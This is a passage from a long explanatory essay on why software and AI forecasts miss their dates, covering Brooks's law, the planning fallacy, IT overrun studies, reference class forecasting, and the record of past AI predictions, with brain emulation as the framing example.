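The record still justifies some suspicion when a project's leader announces a brain within a few years, as Eon has done for the mouse, because the closest precedents all failed. Markram's failed ten-year promise is strong evidence against trusting the next announcement of the same kind. It is very weak evidence on whether the right date is 2050 or 2150, since it rules out only those ten years.

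## Why software projects miss their dates

Markram's team was trying to build something nobody knew how to build, but software also runs late when its makers know in principle how to write it. An emulation project would need plenty of ordinary software, such as a program that loads a complete connectome from a file. Planners have recorded estimates for such work for decades, so a forecaster can check how far off those estimates usually are.

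### Why more programmers may not help

Frederick Brooks managed the development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's 1960s mainframes. It was late and cost far more than planned. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, though he admitted that this was a gross oversimplification.

One of his examples is a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. After two months they have finished only the first month's work, so nine person-months remain. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two. The newcomers have to learn the system, and one of the original three spends the third month teaching them. Only the other two make progress that month, which leaves seven person-months of work for a team of five. They need another 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months instead of four.

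Without the new staff, the original three would have finished after five months. So training alone doesn't make the project later, and Brooks's conclusion depends on the other effects of hiring. Someone has to divide the work again among five people, some finished work is wasted, and the pieces need more testing together. In this example, hiring stops helping once these effects use up three person-months.

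Coordination work tends to grow with the size of the team, because people working on connected parts have to talk to each other. A team of $n$ people contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so three people form 3 pairs, five form 10 and fifty form 1,225. A good manager divides the work so that most pairs never need to talk. Still, a well-funded brain project could probably speed up its proofreading more easily than its software, because proofreaders can work on separate neurons with little coordination.

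### How people predict their own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that one's own task will finish sooner than similar tasks have finished. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students to predict when they would hand in their nearly finished theses. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, but the actual times averaged 55.5. The overrun ratio (actual time divided by estimated time) was 1.64. This understates the overrun, because the averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later.

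The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could. These predictions averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students met even their worst-case date. Their predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer generally did.

In a second study, students predicted when they would finish ordinary tasks such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For schoolwork, they were on average 74% certain of finishing by the time they predicted, but they did so for 37% of the predictions. Telling half of the students in advance that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference, so the earlier result doesn't seem to come from people giving an interviewer hopeful answers.

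Buehler and colleagues had students think aloud while predicting when they would finish a project. About 71% of their remarks described how the work would go, 3% mentioned possible problems, and 7% referred to their own past projects. When asked about an earlier project that ran late, students tended to blame something outside themselves that was unlikely to happen again. A computer that broke last year probably won't break again this year, but some other mishap is quite likely to delay this year's essay.

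The bias disappeared in another experiment when students had to connect their past experience with the new prediction. It also disappeared when people predicted how long someone else's work would take, and they overestimated the time instead. Students' essays are very different from software projects, but *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, lists studies that also found it in paid work.

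### How late software runs

Moløkken and Jørgensen's *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* compared ten surveys of software projects, most from the 1980s and 1990s. Between 60% and 80% of projects exceeded their effort or time estimates, and the typical cost or effort overrun was 30% to 40%. None of the surveys used a random sample. In most, managers reported on their own projects by post, so the true figures could be somewhat worse. A later article by Jørgensen, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation* (InfoQ), puts the average overrun at about 30% and finds little change since the 1980s.

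Average cost overruns hide the worst cases. In *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013) studied 1,471 IT projects that cost 27% more than planned on average, but a sixth of them overran their budgets by an average of 200%. Those projects overran their schedules by almost 70%, only slightly more than the 55% average that CIO Insight's *‘Black Swan’ IT Projects Can Sink Enterprises* (2011) gives for the whole sample.

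*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses the largest dataset, with estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects from companies and US government agencies. The median ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.0, and projects came in under budget about as often as over it. The mean was 1.8 because a few projects cost far more than estimated. The worst was a small job estimated at $1,500 that cost $425,000, about 280 times as much.

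It is hard to say why these projects did so much better at the median than those in the older surveys. Selection may be one reason, since only 29 of the 367 firms approached agreed to share data, and all 29 kept formal records. The researchers also measured overruns against the final business case, when planners may already have corrected early mistakes. Cancelled projects are missing from the data.

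| Evidence | Sample | What overran | Ratio of actual to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buehler and colleagues | 33 student theses | Time | Mean 1.64 |
| Survey by Jenkins and colleagues, in Moløkken and Jørgensen | 72 software projects | Time | 1.22 |
| Study by Little, in Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 106 projects at one company | Time | Mean about 2 |
| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 IT projects | Time | Mean 1.55 |
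| Flyvbjerg and Budzier | 1,471 IT projects | Cost | Mean 1.27 |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 4,677 IT projects | Cost | Median 1.0, mean 1.8 |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe the extreme cases with a power law, a curve on which very large values are rare but much less so than on a bell curve. Above some starting point $x_0$, the chance that a ratio exceeds $x$ is

$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-(\alpha - 1)}.$$

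A smaller $\alpha$ makes extreme values more common. For projects that cost at least twice their estimate, the researchers found an $\alpha$ of 2.3, so 5% of them should reach 20 times the estimate. Schedules for 962 projects gave an $\alpha$ of 3.3 among those that took at least 8% longer than planned. About one in four of these late projects should take more than twice as long as planned, 3% more than five times as long, and 0.6% more than ten times as long. Extreme overruns are therefore less of a concern when forecasting dates than when forecasting costs.

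Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that overruns follow a power law because problems spread between connected parts of a system. They simulated a project with 300 components, about half of them connected to nothing and one connected to 75 others. In each run, one random component overran, and the overrun spread to every component that depended on it. After 5,000 runs, the totals fitted a power law, but only above about 29 times the original estimate, a level that hardly any real project reaches. They also partly built in the size of the first overrun by letting it range up to the largest ratio in their data. The idea is plausible, but the simulation is weak support for it.

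### The Chaos figures

Many articles on late software quote much worse numbers from the Standish Group, an American consultancy. Its first "Chaos" report, in 1994, found that 84% of projects finished late or over budget, or never finished. *The CHAOS Manifesto* (Standish Group, 2011) reported that by 2010, 37% of projects succeeded, 21% failed, and 42% were "challenged", meaning that they finished but missed their targets for time, cost or features.

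Nobody outside Standish can check how it chose the projects. Moløkken and Jørgensen asked several times, but the company refused to say because the details were business secrets. From the questionnaire on its website, they suspected that respondents had to report projects that finished early as "less than 20% overrun", which would raise the average. The average cost overrun for 1994 is also unclear. Their review gives it as 89%, while their paper *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* gives it as 189% and argues that there are reasons to doubt that figure. The two figures may have been confused because a project that costs 189% of its estimate has overrun by 89%.

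In *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010), Eveleens and Verhoef identified a deeper problem, which is that Standish's measure of accuracy is one-sided. A company that doubles every estimate before announcing it will nearly always finish on time and within budget, so it counts as successful even though its estimates are useless for planning. When they applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts from 1,211 real projects, the results did not reflect how good the forecasts were. Many projects may disappoint their owners, as the Chaos figures suggest, but the figures can't be used to correct a forecast completion date.

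### Ten tasks of one week each

A project can run late even if nobody is optimistic about any part of it. Suppose it consists of ten consecutive tasks, each equally likely to take more or less than a week. A planner adds the ten medians and promises to finish in ten weeks.

The trouble is that a task can't finish more than a week early, but it can finish many weeks late. A lognormal distribution has this lopsided shape, and Little's 106 software projects fitted one fairly well. It describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve, with a spread called $\sigma$. With a median of one week and $\sigma = 1$, one task in ten takes longer than 3.6 weeks. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median multiplied by $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the expected total is

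$$10 \times e^{1/2} \approx 10 \times 1.65 = 16.5 \text{ weeks}.$$

The project has about a one-in-eight chance of finishing within the promised ten weeks. The median total is about 15 weeks, and the project has a one-in-ten chance of taking more than about 25.

These odds assume that the tasks' durations are independent. In practice, the same weak programmer or bad design may slow everything down. In the extreme case, all ten tasks take equally long. The expected total is still 16.5 weeks, but the median drops to ten and the chance of exceeding 36 weeks rises to one in ten. The project then meets the planner's promised date half the time, but runs much later when it misses.

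The expected total depends heavily on the assumed spread of $\sigma = 1$. If $\sigma$ were 0.5, the expected total would be only 11.3 weeks. Planners can therefore shorten the likely delay by learning more about the uncertain tasks before they promise a date, even if none of the medians change.

### Ranges that are too narrow

Careful planners give a range instead of a single number, but their ranges are usually too narrow. *Better Sure than Safe?*, by Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken, describes an earlier study in which student programmers gave minimum and maximum times and were 98% sure the actual time would fall between them. Only 60% of the actual times did. Training the students to think harder about the minimum and maximum raised this to about 70%.

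Experience helps slowly, if people get feedback. Jørgensen and Teigen gave 12 professionals 30 completed tasks and asked for ranges they were 90% sure contained the true figure, which they revealed after each answer. The ranges contained 64% of the true figures for the first ten tasks and 81% for the last ten. Few programmers get such feedback at work. When Jørgensen and colleagues looked through more than 100 industrial projects, they found only three that had recorded both an estimated range and the actual effort for each activity in a comparable form, and even those records needed some rearranging.

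Giving too narrow a range is a separate mistake from centring it too early. A forecaster who says "ten weeks, give or take one" about the project above has made both mistakes. Changing the forecast to "16 weeks, give or take one" corrects the bias, but the project will still usually finish outside the range. Similarly, the thesis students' worst-case dates were only 6.9 days too early on average, compared with 21.6 days for their best guesses, but the typical miss was about 23 days for both, because the later dates were too late for some students and still too early for others.

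Bias and wide spread also occur separately. The 4,677 IT projects had almost no bias at the median but an enormous spread. Multiplying every budget by 1.8 would have made most of them too high and given little protection against the worst cases.

### Projects that could finish early

Some estimates are too long. Jørgensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which programmers typically overestimated small tasks and underestimated large ones. Planners may overestimate small tasks because they allot a minimum time, perhaps half a day, even to a task that takes ten minutes. In the older surveys, 10% to 14% of projects came in under budget, but only 4% finished ahead of schedule in the one survey that counted early finishes.

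Early finishes may be rare partly because people use the time they have. In 1955 the historian C. Northcote Parkinson joked that work expands to fill the time available, and the students in Buehler and colleagues' second study behaved much as he described. Those with deadlines expected to finish their schoolwork in 5.9 days but took 11.0, and the work was due in 12.9. Their finishing times followed the deadline closely, even though their predictions had little to do with it.

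If a programmer on the ten-task project finishes a task early but keeps polishing it until the week is over, the next task never starts early, while every delay still pushes it back. The expected length of each task rises from 1.65 to 1.89 weeks, and the expected total rises from 16.5 to 18.9 weeks. This polishing also makes old records harder to interpret, since a project that finished exactly on time might have been able to finish much sooner.

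Sometimes a new method makes an estimate far too long. Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, was written in the programming language Zig until 2026. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it in Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that AI agents did it in 11 days, for about $165,000 at public prices. Treating his year as the forecast gives an overrun ratio of 0.03.

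The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes the stages of the rewrite. Sumner ran 64 copies of the Claude model in parallel, in four separate working copies of the code, and each change went through two further reviews to find faults. The agents rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. None of it compiled at that point, and they spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output for mistakes and changing their instructions.

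Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he used a model that was not yet public, so this is a company's account of its own product. The job also suited AI agents unusually well. The old code specified what the new code should do, and Sumner had a test suite of a million checks that worked for either language. The agents could translate thousands of files in parallel, which avoids much of the coordination that worried Brooks.

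How long a project took also depends on what counts as finished. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found on 19 July that the Rust version of Bun was already running inside Anthropic's Claude Code, on what seem to be millions of devices. Bun's developers had set its version number to 1.4.0 on 17 May, but nine weeks later that version had still not appeared in an ordinary release. A forecaster would record 11 days for the rewrite if they counted to the first working version and more than two months if they waited for the official release, though both are much less than a year.

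### When AI slows people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they already knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with it. After the trial, they still believed AI had cut their time by about 20%.

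That last finding is a reason to doubt forecasts made from memory. The developers had just done the work and were still wrong about whether they had been faster or slower, so a team's impression that its tools have doubled its speed is not a good reason to halve its schedule.

The trial tested tools from the first half of 2025, which are much less capable than those Sumner used. METR's follow-up in February 2026 did not settle whether newer tools had changed the result. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, METR warned that the choice of participants and tasks could have distorted its new figures, and called the estimate for newly recruited developers "very weak evidence". This kind of trial gets harder to run as tools improve, because the people who gain most from AI may refuse to work without it.

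The same review reports more recent figures from Faros AI, a company that sells software for tracking what programmers do at work. The figures cover 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams up to May 2026. Individual developers were still producing more than before, but the time spent reviewing their changes, the number of bugs per developer and the number of failures per change all grew several times faster than output. These are observations from one vendor's customers, so other changes at those companies may have contributed.

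If the pattern holds more widely, AI speeds up writing code and moves the delay to checking it. A project might spend four months writing code and six months reviewing, testing and fixing it. Writing the code ten times faster would cut the total from 10 months to 6.4, but if the extra code made checking take 60% longer, the total would return to 10 months. Bun avoided most of this delay because its tests existed before the rewrite began. A brain emulation project could expect similar gains when moving an existing simulator to a new supercomputer, because it could check the new program's results against the old one's.

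### Forecasting from past projects

The usual correction for all this is reference class forecasting. Instead of asking how this project will go, one asks how long similar projects took compared with their estimates. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, a paper for project managers, traces the method to Daniel Kahneman, who first described the planning fallacy with Amos Tversky, and his co-author Dan Lovallo. Flyvbjerg later simplified it by comparing predicted with actual costs in a large sample. For a date, it works like this:

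1. Collect past projects of a similar kind whose planners recorded an estimate at a similar stage. These are the reference class.
2. Divide each project's actual time by its estimate, and put the ratios in order.
3. Decide how sure the forecast has to be, and find the ratio that this share of the past projects stayed within.
4. Multiply the new estimate by that ratio.

Suppose ten past projects had ratios of actual to estimated duration of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0, and a team estimates 24 months for the next one. Half of the past projects stayed within 1.2 times their estimates, so the team has roughly an even chance of finishing within 29 months. Eight of the ten stayed within 1.8 times, so the team can be 80% confident of finishing within 43 months. This method corrects both the central estimate and the range without requiring the team to imagine what will go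 wrong.

*Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the method, tells planners to ignore everything that makes their own project special. That is probably too strict when past records show that a special feature, such as size, matters. But the advice guards against a real weakness in how people judge their own work. Jørgensen and colleagues cite a study of maintenance work in which a crude rule, based only on whether a task was small or large, predicted serious problems better than the programmers who did the work.

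The first step, choosing a reference class, is the hardest. With the averages in the table above, a 24-month estimate becomes 29 months if the reference class is Jenkins's projects, 37 months if it is Flyvbjerg and Budzier's, and 48 months if it is Little's. All three are collections of software or IT projects, and the method has no rule for deciding which one a new project belongs to. A planner who wants an early date can pick the class with the smallest average overrun and still appear rigorous.

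Small classes also provide little information about extreme delays. If one project in 50 takes five times as long as planned, a class of ten will contain no such project about 80% of the time. Cancelled projects cause another error because they have no final ratio and usually drop out of the data. If a fifth of similar projects never finish, the chance of finishing by any date, however distant, is at most 80%. The team in the example would have about a 64% chance of finishing within 43 months, not 80%.

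Old reference classes appear to remain useful as tools improve. Average overruns stayed at about 30% between the 1980s and the 2010s, even though programming changed enormously. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant trend in the projects they studied, which finished between 2002 and 2014. This is probably because planners shorten their estimates, or attempt harder projects, as their tools improve. AI could therefore make software projects much shorter but leave the ratio of actual to estimated time about the same. A forecaster should check whether an estimate already assumes help from AI before reducing it to account for AI.

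Every ratio in the table comes from people who had at least a rough idea of what they needed to write. No comparable data exist for programs that nobody yet knows how to write, so multiplying an estimate for the missing parts of a brain model by 1.5 or 2 would give a false impression of accuracy.

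## Dating software that nobody yet knows how to write

A team that has translated 40 of a program's 100 files into a new language in four months will probably need about six more, because the remaining files are much like the finished ones. Mathematicians can't make the same estimate for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. They have proved many related results, but nobody can say what fraction of a proof those results add up to. For now, working out the rules that would turn a brain map into a working model is more like searching for that proof than translating files.

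### When nobody can list the remaining steps

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) call the two kinds of work "grind" and "insight". They think people predict grind fairly well, at least when the forecaster isn't part of the project. Video game release dates are often too optimistic but seldom absurd, even though making a game takes a lot of creative work. Insight is much harder to date, and harder in AI than in mathematics, because a mathematician can at least state the Riemann hypothesis, whereas nobody knows which ideas AI is missing.

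Armstrong and Sotala treat brain emulation as a problem of grind rather than insight, and consider it one of the few routes to AI for which anyone has made that case convincingly. That seems right for scanning and tracing, but doubtful for the step after them. Sandberg, who co-wrote the roadmap they had in mind, built his own model, in which the time needed to develop a scanner has a standard deviation of 10 years and the time needed for the neuroscience has one of 30. He also doubted that anyone could estimate progress on interpreting the scans, because the right reference class "will become apparent too late to be useful".

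If missing measurements are the only obstacle, the Human Genome Project, which took 13 years, might be a fair comparison. If neurons depend on some mechanism that nobody has described, a better comparison might be superconductivity, which physicists discovered in 1911 and did not explain until 1957. Researchers will have done much of the work by the time they know which comparison fits.

The simplest model of an unsolved problem gives it a fixed chance $p$ of being solved each year. The chance of a solution within $k$ years is then

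$$1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

If the chance of a solution each year, $p$, is 3.5%, the chance of having one reaches 50% after about 19 years. If ten years pass without a solution, the 50% point is still about 19 years away, because the failed attempts did not reduce a known amount of remaining work.

In practice nobody knows $p$, and a long wait suggests that it is low. Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula for such cases, starts by treating every yearly chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $n$ years without success, the chance of success within the next $k$ years is

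$$\frac{k}{n + k + 1}.$$

The worm's wiring map is 40 years old and nobody has yet built a validated emulation of the worm, so $n$ is 40. The chance of having one reaches 10% after about five more years, 50% after 41 and 90% after 369. If we count instead from the start of OpenWorm, 15 years ago, the median falls from 41 years to 16. The rule ignores better tools and bigger budgets, so neither median is a good forecast. But it shows how little a forecaster can learn from elapsed time alone, since even with $n$ at 40, the middle 80% of the probability runs from 2031 to the 2390s.

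### Whether software follows hardware

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI project in 1963, did not think forecasters could date software from hardware by assuming that good programs appear soon after computers become fast enough for them. Muehlhauser (2016), in a review of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes him saying in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He expected this to take between five and 500 years. Thirty years later, in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of the 1970s would have been fast enough if people had known how to program them. He said nobody could predict when the field would succeed because it lacked fundamental ideas.

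Moravec, McCarthy's student, came to the opposite view. In the early 1970s he found that Stanford's mainframe was far too slow for even basic vision in real time. In 1974 he proposed building a giant computer first and then evolving the programs on it. He later pointed out that robots began to drive long distances in the 1990s, after robotics researchers' computers had become up to 100 times faster.

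The best evidence on this dispute comes from deep learning, in which programmers train many-layered networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data. In 2012 such a network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Researchers had been using its training method, backpropagation, since the 1980s. It adjusts the network's connections by working backwards from each error. The main changes since then were faster chips and far more labelled pictures. Epoch AI estimates that training the network took about 5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken a 1-MIPS computer of the 1970s about 16,000 years.

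McCarthy could have replied that a cleverer program would need much less computing. Nobody has written such a program, although we can't prove that it's impossible, so Moravec seems to have been more right about what was holding AI back. McCarthy was right that AI also needed new ideas. One was the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models.

Moravec's view is much less helpful for forecasting emulation. Training lets a computer search a vast number of possible settings, and any that recognise cats will do. An emulation has to match one particular brain. Many models fit the recordings of that brain, and more computing power won't show which is right. Nobody has yet emulated the worm, although a laptop is fast enough to run the emulation.

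Bostrom agreed with Moravec that slow hardware explained AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s, but he made a separate estimate for the software. He argued that the brain probably learns by only a few rules and that the cortex starts out fairly uniform. When experimenters rerouted visual signals to the hearing area of newborn ferrets, for example, that area became sensitive to visual features. If he was right, researchers would need to learn only the brain's basic principles, and he made a "wild guess" that this would take about 15 years, until 2012.

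Deep learning did take off in 2012, but with backpropagation, which Bostrom had said "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. He correctly predicted that large networks with little built-in structure could learn a great deal, but he was wrong about where the method would come from. His guess was about when programmers could use the brain's principles without modelling it realistically, so it didn't give a date for emulation. Even about AI, he was less confident than his paper sounded. In 2008 he added that he thought superintelligence by 2033 was less than 50% likely.

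In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier attacked the assumption that software improves along with chips. He thought the reverse was closer to the truth, since programs grew slower and more bloated as processors got faster. His new laptop was far faster than the one he had used ten years earlier, but it had to run overnight to index its files, which had taken the old one an hour.

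Part of the reason is that, for many programs, doubling the data more than doubles the work. If the work grows with the square of the data, a computer that is 100 times faster still takes 100 times longer to process 100 times as much data. Lanier also blamed "brittleness", by which he meant that software fails instead of tolerating small mismatches, so every new part has to fit the old code exactly.

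Much of this is still true of ordinary software, but deep learning is a large exception. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. The price of computing fell more slowly. Trained networks are also less brittle in Lanier's sense, because a small change in the input doesn't usually make them crash. He had allowed for something like this when he claimed that faster chips would not be enough without "unforeseen intellectual achievements".

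His point about scaling could still matter for brains. The computation needed to run a model grows roughly in proportion to its number of synapses, which is manageable. But if experimenters had to test every pair of neurons, they would have 45,451 pairs to test in the worm and nearly 10 billion in the fly.

### Dates that came too early

In 1957 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he wrote that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that Simon still expected people to keep the advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or dealing with customers face to face, so he wasn't predicting the end of human work. His technical claim was still wrong, because no machine in 1980 could do most human jobs at any price.

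The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would take over the hardest scientific problems in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years, but that range also passed without one.

Some of the best-known early failures may not have been real forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could look after itself on the moon for months, although the real robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

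Machine translation shows how a promising start can mislead. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences using 250 words and six rules of grammar. Léon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side, said that translation by computer in important fields might be a reality in three to five years. Researchers knew how to add words to the dictionary. But choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word often takes knowledge of the world, and nobody knew how to put that into a program. Twelve years later a US advisory committee found no machine translation of general scientific text and none "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled funding for the research. Translation programs eventually became good, mostly by learning from existing translations instead of following rules that linguists wrote.

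### Dates that came too late

Go, an East Asian board game, has far too many possible moves for a program to win by the kind of search that worked in chess. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat the best human players. McCarthy still called Go programs "very bad players" in 2007. He thought they would have to divide a position into parts, analyse each one and then work out how the parts affect each other, as people do. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest programs, guessed that victory was about ten years away. Less than two years later, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself, and nobody had programmed McCarthy's method into it.

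Experts surveyed about AI milestones have predicted some too early and others too late. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander checked a 2016 survey in which 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. As of 2023, their predictions had proved too early for six milestones, too late for six, and correct to the year for writing a high-school history essay. When a new group answered the same questions in 2022, nine milestones came sooner than the median expert expected and none came later. Three of the nine had already happened by the time of the survey. OpenAI's ChatGPT reached another five about three months after it, although the experts had expected those to take four to ten years.

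Alexander suspects that respondents picked a number of years that sounded right for an easy or a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked. The median predicted date moved only three years later in the six years between the surveys. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky.

| Forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait | Overrun ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, 1954: machine translation in important fields | 3 to 5 years | More than 12 years | More than 2.4 |
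| Simon, 1957: a computer beats the world chess champion | 10 years | 40 years | 4 |
| Hut, 1997: a computer beats the best Go players | 100 years or more | 19 years | Below 0.2 |
| Coulom, 2014: the same | About 10 years | Under 2 years | Below 0.2 |
| Experts, 2016: a high-school history essay | 7 years | 7 years | 1 |
| Experts, 2022: five tasks that ChatGPT soon managed | 4 to 10 years | 3 months | 0.03 to 0.06 |

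AI has progressed in mathematics even faster than the experts of 2022 expected. Their median date for a program that could prove theorems worthy of a top journal was 2037, 29 years earlier than the 2016 group's. On Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check, the best system scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Between the two scores, Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so they aren't strictly comparable. But the update dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, too few to explain most of the rise. A solution to a set problem is easier to check than a publishable theorem, but 2037 now looks late for such a theorem too.

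The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it similarly says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters' tendency to underestimate AI progress is fairly new. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters were expecting progress to be too fast. Over the next two years, language models improved faster than most experts expected, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. A forecaster who had corrected for the apparent bias of 2021 by predicting slower progress would have underestimated it even more.

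### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala tried to judge many AI forecasters at once. Two researchers at what is now MIRI had searched literature published since 1950 and collected 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the source was a group. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged.

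The method required some guesswork. "Within 100 years" may count as a range with a midpoint 50 years away, while "in about 100 years" counts as 100 years away, though the speakers may have meant much the same thing.

The predicted dates differed widely, often by 50 years or more, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. This was true of 34% of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert and 39% of the other 33. They could estimate the forecaster's lifespan for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The data therefore did not support the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death.

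Armstrong and Sotala (2012) concluded that experts predicted no better than anyone else, but this result rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than on a model or an argument. Moravec, Kurzweil and three others were therefore in both the expert and non-expert groups.

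When Armstrong redid the analysis by group, 54% of predictions from people working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people outside AI and futurism. The groups do differ, although each is small. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but argued that there are still good reasons to doubt expert dates, because experts contradict each other, many of their past dates have failed, and they rarely get the quick feedback that builds skill in other fields.

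The contradictions are the strongest part of that case, since dates 50 years apart can't all be right. The failures are weaker evidence. Armstrong and Sotala found that 15 failed predictions had a similar spread of waiting times to the whole set, and inferred that recent predictions probably had the same faults. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in 1995, 2005 and 2015, ten people each predicted AI in 10 years, ten in 20 years and ten in 30. By 2020, 30 predictions would have failed, 20 of them ten-year predictions and none of them 30-year ones. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waiting times than the whole set, even if forecasters' habits never change. If the waiting times are similar, the older and newer predictions probably differed.

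A more direct comparison found that predictions from before and after 2000 had a similar spread. The six predictions made before 1980 were unusually optimistic, but the median estimate in a 1972 survey of computer scientists was 50 years, longer than in most modern surveys. The early optimism may have been mostly limited to people who volunteered predictions.

The sample has other problems. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, AI Impacts removed duplicates, survey results and some entries that weren't about general AI. After a few additions, 65 predictions remained, and their median date was still 2030. Public statements in the set gave dates up to about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the predictions came from three sources: the first AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, and one interviewer's subjects in 2011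 and 2012. The 95 dates therefore amount to far fewer than 95 independent opinions.

The clustering is also only weak evidence against the forecasters. Someone who believed that AI had a 3.5% chance of arriving each year would always say "about 19 years", whether in 1970 or 2010. An estimate that stays the same suggests that forecasters learned little from the years that passed, but there may have been little to learn about a problem that was still unsolved.

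### Widening the range

The natural way to widen a forecast for an unsolved problem is to multiply and divide the expected wait by the same factor. The table above includes a wait four times longer than expected and others less than a fifth as long. Suppose a neuroscientist thinks the rules for building a working brain model will take 20 years. Allowing for an error of a factor of four either way gives a range of five to 80 years, or 2031 to 2106. This may be too wide, because famous forecasts like those in the table probably missed by more than ordinary ones. But the 2016 survey used two wordings of a question about full human-level automation, and the median answers were 2061 and 2138, so wording alone can move a date by 77 years.

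To move the centre of the range, a forecaster needs different evidence, namely that forecasts in the reference class missed mostly in one direction. Ordinary programming projects mostly finish late, so a forecaster can lengthen the estimate for a connectome loader by the usual overrun. But recent AI benchmark results have come sooner than forecast, and tracing neurons has taken less labour than estimated. There are no forecasts with known outcomes for the rules that turn a map into a model. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much even from the long-range forecasts that do exist, partly because many were too vague to score.

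AI's record of beating its forecasts justifies earlier dates only for the parts of emulation work that a computer can check quickly, such as tracing neurons or speeding up a simulator. A mathematics program can test millions of attempts on computers alone, but a proposed rule for how synapses change has to be tested in an experiment on living tissue. AI may well suggest better rules and experiments, so the early end of the range should allow for that. The central estimate should not change until predictions about brain models, rather than about mathematics or chat, start coming true ahead of time.

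The range may also stay wide until shortly before success. Sandberg warns that if neuroscience is the last condition met, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after outsiders had long seen no progress and stopped watching. A validated emulation of the worm would be a good reason to narrow the range, because it would show which measurements were enough. Researchers could then list the same measurements for the zebrafish and the fly and estimate how long each would take.

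## Combining the estimates into one probability

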